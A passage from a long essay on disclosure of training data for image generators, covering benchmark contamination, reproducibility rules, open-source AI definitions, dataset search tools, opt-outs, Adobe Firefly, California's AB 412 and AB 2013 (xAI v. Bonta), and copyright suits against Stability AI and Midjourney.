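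FID is especially vulnerable to the first problem. Heusel and colleagues calculated its statistics for real pictures from the training images, so a generator that stored its training set and returned random pictures from it would score close to 0. Some generators score suspiciously well. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports an FID of 1.68 for real photographs set aside for validation and 1.01 for a generator called BAR-L. Taken literally, these scores would mean that BAR-L's pictures are more realistic than photographs.

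BAR-L's low FID is probably due more to developers spending years choosing designs that lower FID than to copying. The same paper repeats the comparison with DINOv2, a newer network, in place of Inception-v3, and the photographs score 14 while BAR-L scores 47 (lower is better). If BAR-L were mostly returning its training pictures, it should have done well with both networks. The researchers could run this check because they could generate as many pictures as they needed, but it can only rule out copying on a large scale.

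Finding smaller overlaps requires searching the training set. A researcher would make a fingerprint of every test photograph, look for matches among the training images, remove the matching photographs from the test and score the model again. OpenAI could check DALL·E for overlap because it had the training set, but outsiders cannot do the same for Imagen.

Prompts raise the same problem. A model trained on a benchmark's prompts, or on pictures that another model made from them, may do well on that benchmark and poorly elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues trained i1 partly on the FLUX-Reason-6M dataset and tested it partly on PRISM-Bench, and they credit both to the same 2026 paper. This doesn't show that the prompts overlap, but readers can notice the connection and search the dataset. Nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for Qwen-Image.

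New test sets help only for a while. GPIC's separate test photographs protect the results of anyone who trains only on GPIC, but they come from public websites, so a company that collects pictures from the whole web may already have them. The company could search its own data for the test photographs and publish the result, or let outsiders submit test pictures to a private search service. Either would be much better than nothing, and the company would not have to release any images.

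### What conferences ask for

Conferences could require disclosure for publication, but NeurIPS only encourages it. Authors must complete a checklist or have their paper rejected. In the checklist, they state whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. The NeurIPS guidelines list "no because the code is proprietary" as an acceptable answer. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply because its code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

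NeurIPS expects authors who present a new model to let other researchers check the results, by giving them either access to the model or a way to rebuild it. Access through a hosted service is enough, even if it is limited to registered users. A company with a closed image generator could therefore meet this expectation by letting researchers enter prompts. They could then check the quality of the images, but not the company's explanation for that quality.

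The conference's Code of Ethics, in its main handbook for authors (NeurIPS, 2026), is firmer. Authors should give enough information for others to reproduce their results, though a description of the code can suffice. They should also stop using datasets that the creators have taken down, except for audits or criticism. This second rule can conflict with reproducibility. For example, faithfully reproducing a model trained on the original LAION-5B, which LAION withdrew in 2023, would probably break it.

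NeurIPS 2026 also gives researchers a reason to test published claims, with an official track for such papers. The organisers say that these studies earn little credit because they propose nothing new, and that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. Even for this track, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* strongly recommends sharing code but does not require it.

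### Data, or information about data

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. To meet it, a developer must release the weights and the code used to prepare the data and train the model, but not the data itself. The definition requires only enough information about the data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system" (BigDATAwire, 2024). This includes a list of any publicly available training data and where to get it.

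The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends its position mainly on practical grounds. It argues that a rule requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed models could still learn from everything else. According to an article for All Things Open, EU law allows developers to copy some protected works for training but not to redistribute them, and nobody could build an open-source model on private medical records. OSI also worried about incentives, pointing out in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that developers who name questionable sources attract trouble that secretive competitors avoid.

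Critics reply that describing the data is no substitute for releasing it. A developer at Debian (2024), a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, wrote: "No data, no trust. No data, no security. No data, no freedom." Kuhn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, argued that the term's meaning now differs significantly from what most advocates of software freedom believe. In the version published by the Software Freedom Conservancy, where Kuhn works, he adds that OSI had very few generative systems to examine in 2024 and so tended to accept the first developers' practices as legitimate. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, still opposed the new one a year later, according to FOSS Force (2025).

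Not all researchers agree with the critics. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Capacity Media in *Show Your Training Data* that the definition supports the needs of independent machine-learning researchers.

The disagreement is partly about which kind of repetition matters. An earlier draft from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) referred to recreating a system with "the same or similar data", which describes reaching a finding with new materials. A good description of the data may well be enough for that, but the critics are right that it is not enough to rerun the experiment or to search for test photographs. For most leading image models the dispute makes no practical difference yet, since Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and ERNIE-Image came without training code and so do not meet even OSI's definition.

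The Model Openness Framework, which researchers published in March 2024, avoids a single yes-or-no test. It has three classes:

- Class III, Open Model, covers the final weights, the network's design and documentation such as a model card.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and testing the model.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training data, the code that prepared it and a research paper.

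The Open Source Initiative based an early checklist on this framework, and the organization's final definition falls between Classes II and I. The classes are more useful to researchers than the label "open source" because they show what an outsider can do with a release. A Class II release lets someone repeat the training procedure on other images, and a Class I release also lets them repeat it on the original ones.

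### Whether weights are enough

Many researchers never train an image generator, and the weights are enough for much of their work. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) aims to stop Stable Diffusion from producing harmful pictures without changing the model. It uses a language model to rewrite risky prompts and a second model to check each picture, and it tries again if the picture fails. On one set of risky prompts, the score for inappropriate content fell from 0.36 to 0.06, while results for ordinary prompts barely changed. Lee and colleagues needed a copy of Stable Diffusion that stayed the same throughout the experiment, but they did not need its training set.

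Weights also remove much of the trouble with FID, because a researcher who has them can generate new pictures from several models and score them all with one program instead of relying on the numbers in each developer's paper. Researchers can also use the weights to look for training pictures that the model has memorised, but a particular picture may still have been in the training set even if the search finds nothing.

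Researchers cannot tell from a model's weights alone how much of its score came from luck. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of a small generator with the same recipe but different random seeds, and scored each on ten sets of pictures. The FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining the model changed the score 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures from the same weights. A researcher who downloads one finished model can measure only the effect of generating new pictures, and will probably be far too confident in the result.

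Luck can also make a method look more efficient. In the same study, a lucky run sometimes reached a given score with half the computing power that an unlucky one needed. If a paper reports training twice as fast from one run per method, the speedup could be due entirely to luck. Dufour and colleagues recommend repeating the training several times and treating any FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. That threshold seems too lenient for comparing single runs, because 1.3% is one standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about half of all pairs of runs with the same recipe would differ by more than that.

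Few developers can afford to follow this advice, and the NeurIPS checklist lists the cost of computing as one acceptable reason to omit error bars. Dufour and colleagues worked with fairly small models that generate images from a category, such as a breed of dog, rather than from written prompts. The spread for a large text-to-image model could be wider or narrower, and outsiders would need the training code and data to measure it.

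The case for releasing data, code and weights is therefore strongest for papers about how to train a model, and much weaker for papers that only use one. Researchers can compare training methods on a shared public dataset, such as MONET or GPIC, if developers release their training code, so not every company has to publish its images. But researchers do need a company's own training set when the claim is about that company's model, for example that a certain filter improved Qwen-Image.

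## The case for disclosure to artists, people in the pictures and the public

Many people who call for transparency want to know whether a particular picture was used in training, and have no wish to retrain a model themselves. The photographer with the frozen red boat needs a yes or a no, and she would not want a company to answer by posting her photograph for anyone to download. Someone whose holiday snapshot ended up in a training set has even less reason to want it republished.

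Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody can exercise a right over a use they don't know about. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a proposed state law, quotes the bill's author as saying that copyright owners "must first know how their materials have been used". The Muse's *Standing strong*, a newsletter post in support of the bill, compares the demand to the list of ingredients on a bar of chocolate. The comparison is slightly off, because such a list names cocoa and sugar but not the farms, which makes it closer to a list of sources than to what the photographer wants.

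### Who needs what

| Who asks | What they want to know | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Artist or photographer | Is my picture in the training set? | A search that accepts a picture and also finds cropped or resized copies |
| Person in a picture | Am I in there, and can I get the picture out? | A search, and someone with the power to delete the entry |
| Auditor | How much of the set is illegal, mislabelled or made by AI? | The images, or a random sample of them |
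| Regulator | Did the developer collect the pictures lawfully and respect opt-outs? | Sources, dates of collection and filters |
| Business customer | Could someone sue us over what we publish? | Proof of licences, and the share of the set they cover |

Only the auditor has to look at the pictures, and none of the five needs the developer to publish them. EU and Californian law already require general descriptions of training data, but these cannot answer the artist's question or that of the person in a picture.

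Copyright owners and people who appear in pictures may get different treatment even from the same organisation. On its page *Questions, answered*, LAION offers a removal form to EU citizens who appear in a picture that its datasets link to. It refuses requests from copyright owners, arguing that EU and German law let a research organisation use their work and that its datasets contain only links. When a request succeeds, LAION can delete the entry from its own files and future releases, but not from old copies that circulate as torrents.

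### Have I Been Trained

In 2022 a group of artists called Spawning opened a website, Have I Been Trained, that let anyone search the 5.85 billion records of LAION-5B. A PetaPixel writer uploaded one of his published photographs (*You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI*, 2022). The site found it, with a similarity of 97%, and another search found more pictures from the same shoot.

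According to its own description, *Have I Been Trained?*, the site relied on CLIP, the model LAION had used to match pictures with text. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and similar pictures and phrases get similar lists. Software from the LAION community had already stored these lists in an index. When a visitor uploaded a photograph or typed a phrase, the site converted it to a list, looked up the most similar lists and showed the pictures they belonged to. Visitors could later search by web domain too, according to Xataka On's *‘Have I Been Trained?’ Is a Site That Helps You Find Out*.

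A match showed that LAION had listed the picture, but not that a particular model had learned from it. A search of LAION-5B could not establish whether DALL·E or Midjourney had been trained on the picture.

The search worked on faces too. In a short blog post, *Have I Been Trained?*, Werdmuller (2022) describes uploading a photo of his face and finding himself in the dataset, along with pictures of his friends. That was useful to him, but a stranger with a photo of him could have run the same search. A company that offered face search would probably have to check who was searching.

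Have I Been Trained depended on a public dataset, LAION-5B, which LAION withdrew in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found suspected child sexual abuse material in it. Willison notes in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* that his own smaller search tool, which covered 12 million LAION images, has been unavailable since the same month. Have I Been Trained later went under maintenance, according to datalicenses.pages.dev's *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*.

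Only the company that holds a closed training set can build such a site for it, because the index has to start from the pictures or their addresses. Alibaba could build one for Qwen-Image, and OpenAI could build one for ChatGPT Images 2.5, while keeping the pictures private.

### Why the generator's own pictures are poor evidence

Someone who cannot see the training set might study the generator's outputs instead. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested how much this can reveal. The obvious way to check whether a photograph influenced an output is to train a second model without it, then generate again from the same prompt and starting noise. If the result hardly changes, the photograph was not responsible for the output.

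Retraining for every photograph would take far too much computing, so the researchers built each generator out of smaller models and averaged their predictions. With four small models, for example, each of six pictures can be used to train a different pair. Switching off one picture's pair removes all of its influence, while every other picture still has at least one active model trained on it. Because the number of combinations grows quickly, 20 small models are in principle enough for 184,756 pictures.

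For each output y, Dai and Gifford then calculated a "counterfactual radius":

CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, y′ᵢ)

Here y′ᵢ is the output without item i, and d measures the difference between two images. An item could be one picture, all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. For all three kinds of item, the radius shrank as the training set grew, across 24 generators trained on 256 to 162,770 images.

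Resemblance also became a worse guide to which artworks had influenced an output as the training set grew. When Dai and Gifford used a set of 1,336 artworks, removing the painter of the closest match changed the output a great deal. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one output was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing everything by Jones barely changed the output.

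Commercial training sets can be thousands of times larger than any of these, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, though the trend points in that direction. Dai and Gifford cite exceptions from earlier work, in which large commercial models produced near-identical copies of training images about once in a million outputs. Most other tracing methods require access to the model's internal calculations or retraining, as *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out, so most outsiders can't use them.

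Copyright owners normally have to show that a company had access to their work, and Dai and Gifford suggest that a company could use such results to argue that it had none. Dai described the irony to Yavuz (2026) in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". But the Jones painting was in the training set, and a record of that set would show it. Paul Melcher, a photo-licensing specialist, rightly argues in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* that any record of what a model learned from has to exist before training starts, because nobody can recover it from the model afterwards.

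### Opt-outs that nobody can check

Spawning also collected opt-outs, which Stability AI promised to respect when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. Spawning had about 80 million by March 2023, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). Only about 40,000 of them came from people using Have I Been Trained. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock.

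Even a well-meaning developer can miss an opt-out. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that many site owners state their wishes in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. A crawler reads this file when it first records a page, but the developer may download a picture straight from its address months or years later without checking the file again. Spawning therefore kept a registry for developers to check before downloading a picture. The registry lists pictures by address, so if a photographer opts out a picture on her own site, a copy on somebody's travel blog is still available for training.

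A developer who ignores the registry runs little risk, because the photographer cannot see the training set and the generator's pictures will rarely reveal that a photograph was used. The artists behind those 80 million opt-outs have much the same problem. The editors of the European Open Source AI Index found Stability AI's description of the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 unclear, so the artists have no final list against which to check the promise.

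The European Parliament has proposed shifting the burden of proof to developers. On 10 March 2026 it voted 460 to 71 (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*) for a non-binding resolution that asked the European Commission for a "rebuttable presumption". If a developer did not meet its transparency duties, courts would assume that it had used the work in dispute unless it proved otherwise.

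CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, responded that existing opt-out rules already strike a balance and that the proposals could amount to a "compliance tax", according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026). This argument would be more convincing if rights holders could tell whether companies follow those rules.

### Adobe Firefly and the Midjourney pictures

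Adobe launched its image generator Firefly as a beta in March 2023 and marketed it as the "commercially safe" alternative to models trained on scraped pictures. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, Rao told the US Senate on Adobe's behalf that Adobe had trained the first version on licensed images in Adobe Stock, openly licensed content and work whose copyright had expired.

Adobe Stock, a marketplace where photographers and illustrators license their pictures, formally began to accept AI-generated images in late 2022. Contributors had to label them but did not have to name the tool. In June 2023 an Adobe employee told contributors on the chat service Discord that the finished version of Firefly, Adobe's image generator, would not be trained on such images.

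Adobe then decided otherwise. When it released the finished version that September, it paid a bonus to everyone whose pictures it had used, including people who had submitted AI images. One of them, Brian Penny, had uploaded thousands, mostly made with Midjourney, and was surprised to get the money. Another employee explained on Discord that the AI images improved the training set.

The wider public learned of this in 2024 from a Bloomberg report, which The Star republished as *Adobe's 'ethical' Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images*. Adobe replied that only about 5% of Firefly's training images came from other AI tools. It added that moderators check every Adobe Stock submission for protected material, trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. Employees told Bloomberg that colleagues had disagreed since Firefly's early days about training it on AI-generated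 images.

Adobe had licences from the people who uploaded the images, so its public statements were not exactly false. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* calls the company technically correct but not fully transparent, and notes that Midjourney's terms forbid using its output to train other models. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg that the AI images probably made Firefly no less safe for businesses, but undermined its claim to be different. Midjourney had been trained on pictures scraped from the web, so unlicensed work could shape Firefly indirectly, and the bonus went to the uploader rather than to the artists whose work Midjourney had been trained on.

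Outsiders could not have learned this from the kind of disclosure Adobe favoured. Rao had advised the senators that a legal duty to disclose might best go no further than naming datasets or accurately describing the types of data. Adobe Stock is a named dataset, but its name does not show that it included Midjourney pictures. Outsiders also cannot check the 5% figure, and Adobe itself may not know how much came from Midjourney, since contributors did not have to name their tools.

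Adobe has since published a longer statement of its approach, which again describes licensed and public-domain content and does not mention AI-generated stock images. It also promises to indemnify business customers, covering certain costs if they are sued over a Firefly picture. That may be more useful to a buyer than a list of licences, but it does not help an artist who wants to know what Firefly was trained on.

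### Billions of pictures without owners' names

Industry groups object that developers cannot list the works in a training set of billions. California's bill AB 412 is a good test of this objection because its sponsors rewrote it several times. An early version required developers to document every copyrighted work they had used and who owned it, and to send owners a full list of their works within seven days of a request. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, replied for a business coalition that developers could not be expected to know who owns billions of works found on the web. That seems right, since LAION-5B doesn't even record which web page a picture came from.

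The June 2026 version would require much less. A copyright owner would send a work's registration number, and the developer would have 30 days to search its own records, using a method that also catches cropped or resized copies. In *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible* (2026), BSA, the software industry's trade group, objects that a registration number leads only to details such as a title and a date, not to a picture the developer could search for.

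A simple solution to this problem is for the owner to supply a digital fingerprint of the work as well. Earlier drafts of the bill included this, according to its history in CalMatters' *AB 412*. Have I Been Trained searched billions of pictures in 2022, and Jasper Research publishes copy-detection fingerprints for MONET. Even if a training set is too large to demand a list of every owner, its size is a poor reason for refusing to look for one picture.

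BSA's other complaints are harder to answer. Developers clean, replace and delete data as they work, sometimes because privacy law encourages it, and they cannot search data they no longer have. One request could cover hundreds of thousands of works, and each day past the deadline would count as a separate violation, with damages of at least $1,000. Lawmakers could address most of these problems by covering only future models and capping the number of works per request.

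The bill would also have disappointed many artists, since it covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office. If the photographer never registered her picture of the boat, she could not have used the bill. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which kept it from a vote of the full Senate.

### Knowing without being paid

Another objection is that learning whether a work was used for training may not help its owner. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out that US copyright owners have brought more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies without a disclosure law, despite uncertainty about what the training data contained (EFF, 2026). Some judges have already found training lawful. If that view prevails, an American photographer who learns that a company trained on her picture will have no claim to payment.

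Disclosure creates no right to payment, but it can spare a photographer the expense of suing to learn whether a photograph is in a dataset. The photographer may also want to know for other reasons, such as checking that an opt-out worked or deciding whether to keep posting full-size pictures. A person in a picture may only want it deleted. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* calls transparency an essential prerequisite for a licensing market. That is plausible where owners can refuse to let companies train on their work, but where companies may train for free, knowing which works they used gives an artist little bargaining power.

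### Confidential access

Developers could also let a trusted outsider inspect the data instead of publishing it. In the explanatory statement to the European Parliament's report, its lead author, Axel Voss, proposes this for cases where trade secrets prevent publication. The EU Intellectual Property Office would receive the information and tell rights holders how a developer had used their work. The office might need only fingerprints of the pictures, in which case it could answer the photographer without holding the pictures themselves.

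An auditor who wants to know what a training set contains needs to see images, but often not many. If a share p of the set has some property, a random sample of n images estimates it with a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

at the usual 95% level. For p = 0.05 and n = 2,000 the margin is about one percentage point. An auditor could therefore have checked Adobe's 5% figure with 2,000 randomly chosen pictures and their Adobe Stock labels.

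A random sample is likely to miss rare material. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the Stanford researchers found 3,226 suspected instances in LAION-5B. At that rate, a random sample of one million of its 5.85 billion records would contain fewer than one suspected instance on average. An auditor has to scan the whole set to find such images, perhaps by running detection software on the developer's own computers.

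The main weakness of confidential access is that the auditor sees only what the developer hands over. A developer could leave out an embarrassing source, much as Adobe left the AI images out of its public statements. Melcher's signed records from before training would make this harder, because an auditor could compare them with the files. In its report, the Parliament also asks for an intermediary with the powers and resources to assess whether developers comply. If the intermediary lacked those powers, the photographer would still have to rely on the company's own account.

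## The commercial and legal case for secrecy

Some developers object to disclosing any specifics about their training data publicly. They argue that competitors would copy what they have learned, that contracts with suppliers forbid disclosure, and that copyright owners would use the information in court. All three arguments are stronger against publishing the training images than against publishing a description of them.

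### What developers fear losing

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has set out the competitive argument in unusual detail, because it sued to block a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. According to xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a filing in that case, developers spend heavily on finding good sources that their competitors don't use. A rival that saw the list would immediately acquire whatever it was missing.

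xAI gives legal data as an example. Many developers would think of the courts' own websites, but one that also used Justia or the US Government Publishing Office might train a better model. Anyone can visit those websites, so the secret would be that they are worth using. xAI makes similar claims about the amount of data and about cleaning. A rival that knew the cleaning methods, for instance, could see which data xAI believes improve its models most.

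Developers of image generators have comparable know-how. The recaptioning behind MONET and the experiments behind i1 both took a lot of computing, and a rival that reads the results can skip much of that work. How much private data contributes to the performance of leading models is disputed, but a company may want to guard an advantage even if it isn't certain it has one.

Contracts are a narrower reason for secrecy. A photo agency that licenses the same archive to several developers has reason to stop each of them from revealing the price. But a contract can keep the price confidential without hiding the supplier's name. Shutterstock announced in July 2023 that OpenAI would license its pictures for another six years, and IBM named its licensed sources to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. New contracts can also exempt from confidentiality whatever the law requires companies to disclose.

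Disclosing training sources could expose a developer to costly lawsuits, because copyright owners can use a source list to identify whom to sue and as evidence. In the United States, an owner who registered a work in time can normally claim at least $750 for each work infringed, without proving loss. For 100,000 photographs, that minimum would come to $75 million if a court counted each one separately.

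Developers' disclosures suggest that they worry more about lawsuits than about rivals. Alibaba and Baidu described their filters in detail but kept their sources private, whereas a company mainly afraid of copying would presumably guard its filters and captions most closely. Another possible explanation is that good sources are scarcer than good filters. Any competent laboratory can write a program that discards blurred photographs, but it may not be able to obtain the same archive.

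### What counts as a trade secret

Information is a trade secret under California and US federal law if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register it. Publication ends the protection permanently, which is why xAI asked the court to suspend California's disclosure law before deciding the case.

A company that claims a trade secret in court must identify it precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). "Our training data" would be too vague. The company would have to name something like an unusual source or a cleaning method that others don't use, and it can usually ask the court to keep those details out of the public record.

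xAI cites a 2006 federal ruling that a novel combination of public information can qualify as a trade secret. Nobody could claim LAION-5B itself as a secret, since anyone could download it, but a developer might claim the exact proportions in which it mixed LAION images with licensed and synthetic ones.

Trade secret law forbids rivals to steal a secret or use it in breach of confidence, but they may find the same source websites themselves. Accusations of theft can also fail in court. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed xAI's suit because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

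Secrecy motivated by fear of lawsuits does not fit this definition well. Courts ask whether the information would be valuable to a competitor, and a company that hides a source only to avoid paying its owner is not protecting a competitive advantage.

### xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before that date. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a short summary, which it says reveals no secrets, and argued that the state might demand more.

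#### The trade-secret argument

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that this protection can cover trade secrets. xAI argues that a trade secret is essentially the right to keep others out, so a law that forces publication takes the entire property. To show that it guards its data, the company says it uses confidentiality agreements, tells only the staff who need to know where data is stored, ends access when a project ends, and simulates security breaches.

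xAI also argues that it could not have seen the law coming. It began developing models in early 2023, and legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, yet the law covers models released since 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agrees that this retroactive reach could help xAI, because such claims depend on what a company could reasonably expect when it created the secret.

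However, other companies seem to have complied without revealing anything valuable. Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries, and that xAI's claim would be much weaker if California accepted them as sufficient. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad kinds, such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data, and gives 2018 as the approximate start of collection. A rival could not rebuild any dataset from that summary, but xAI's argument would be much stronger against a law that demanded exact proportions.

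#### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. xAI argues that California is forcing it to publish facts it would rather keep private. It adds that the law favours some developers by exempting systems used solely for security, aircraft or national defence. It therefore wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to have a compelling reason for the law and to tailor the law closely to that reason.

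California replies that the summaries help people choose between products. In an appeal brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), it calls the summaries "classic commercial speech". Courts judge rules about commercial speech more leniently than rules about other speech, but the state must still show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary.

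xAI doubts that consumers gain anything. It argues that they care how well a model performs, that tests of its output tell them this, and that only competitors have the expertise to use a list of datasets. This is probably right about somebody choosing a chatbot for everyday questions. It is less convincing for image generators, where some business customers want to know whether a developer had permission to use its training pictures. Adobe marketed Firefly on exactly that point.

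#### The ruling and the appeal

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He agreed that xAI had the right to sue, because it did not want to disclose more and California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he did not find that xAI was likely to win on any of its claims.

Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory qualify as trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. As PPC Land reports, xAI's complaint acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI can still try to supply the missing facts.

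The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that Bernal considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech and applied the more lenient test. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use them, for example to check whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data. But he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, because further evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use or that the law requires too much.

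xAI had also argued that the law was too vague, partly because it does not define "dataset". Bernal noted that xAI used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. The law's list of twelve topics probably made the duty clear enough, he found, though he left open what would happen with more evidence.

xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI, took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its reply brief, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. The free-speech organisation behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sided with California and asked for a relaxed test for laws that require accurate information about products. The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. It had published no decision by 28 November,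 according to Popular AI. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, but legal experts told Transformer that the court's reasoning might undo other transparency laws, including future ones (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). Sokhansanj adds that xAI's narrowest reading of the precedents would also threaten ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection.

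### Whether everyone uses the same data

The digital-policy group Open Future doubts that developers have much to protect. In its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller argue that all the major developers use essentially the same material for the main stage of training, which is whatever public data they can get. If each developer published the websites it had collected most from, as the EU asks in its template for summaries, the lists would be almost identical. Warso and Keller suspect that companies are reluctant to admit this.

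This is Warso and Keller's inference. None of the companies they were writing about, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, had published a summary detailed enough to check. xAI's statement about overlapping datasets partly supports the inference, though xAI also insisted that the remaining differences matter.

The evidence on whether image generators use the same training data is mixed. Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd IF, MOSS-Image and MONET all drew on some version of LAION. But their developers disclosed their sources, and others may keep theirs secret because they use different data. Adobe and Bria say they rely on licensed pictures, which other companies can't simply download.

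Different filtering can also turn similar sources into very different training sets, as it did for MONET and MOSS-Image. Open Future's argument is therefore strong against hiding the names of large public sources, but much weaker against a company that wants to protect the proportions of its data, its filters or an archive that only it has licensed.

A list of training data sources could help a copyright owner even if it were useless to rivals. If every company collected pictures from the same photo-sharing site, none would learn much from another's list, but a photographer who uses that site would learn that a particular company had taken pictures from it.

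### Whether naming a dataset invites lawsuits

Stability AI and Midjourney both offered popular image generators to the public in the summer of 2022. Stable Diffusion's developers named the parts of LAION-5B they had used, whereas Midjourney published no list of its training data. Copyright owners have sued both companies.

#### Suits over Stable Diffusion

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in January 2023, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and two other artists allege that Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site with its own generator, used their work without permission. Andersen had searched for her name on Have I Been Trained, and Judge William Orrick wrote in October 2023 that the results made plausible her belief that LAION included her work. He let her main claim against Stability AI go ahead.

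Orrick dismissed the first claims against Midjourney, partly because the artists had not made clear how the company had used their work. The artists rewrote the complaint and added Runway, and in August 2024 he allowed copyright claims against Midjourney too. A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so Orrick did not find in either ruling that anyone had infringed copyright. By July 2025 the parties were disputing how to handle confidential training data. xAI quotes an order from that month in which, it says, the court recognised that disclosure "raises serious competitive concerns".

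The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 and in the United States a month later. It alleges that the company copied millions of its photographs. Getty could look for its pictures in LAION's public list, and Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a garbled Getty watermark.

In its London case, Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim, ruling that the model does not store copies of the photographs, and found for Getty only on a narrow trade-mark claim about the watermarks. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright. Getty moved its American case from Delaware to California in August 2025.

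EVOX, a company that owns photographs of cars, filed the newest of these suits, *EVOX v. Stability AI*, in July 2026. It alleges that the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion included about 104,000 of its pictures. It also sued Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face. On 12 October, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). They argue that the training was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, and Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model. The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027 and has not ruled.

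Stability AI also argues that EVOX sued too late. American copyright owners normally have three years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, an infringement, and Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022. If the court agrees, publishing the dataset will have protected Stability AI from this claim. A developer that hides its sources would find that defence much harder to use.

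#### Suits over Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed that September. They allege that Midjourney trained its models on their films and television programmes and lets customers generate images of characters such as Darth Vader, the Minions and Batman. With no dataset to search, the studios prompted Midjourney and put the resulting pictures in their complaints. Disney and Universal also quoted a 2022 interview in which Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described its training data as a big scrape of the internet.

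Midjourney responded that training on the studios' work was fair use. A court has ordered the company to hand over training data, so it has not been able to keep its data entirely secret.

#### What the comparison can show

Midjourney has been sued even though it has not published a list of its training sources. The artists named it in the same complaint as Stability AI, and three of the world's largest entertainment companies later sued it too.

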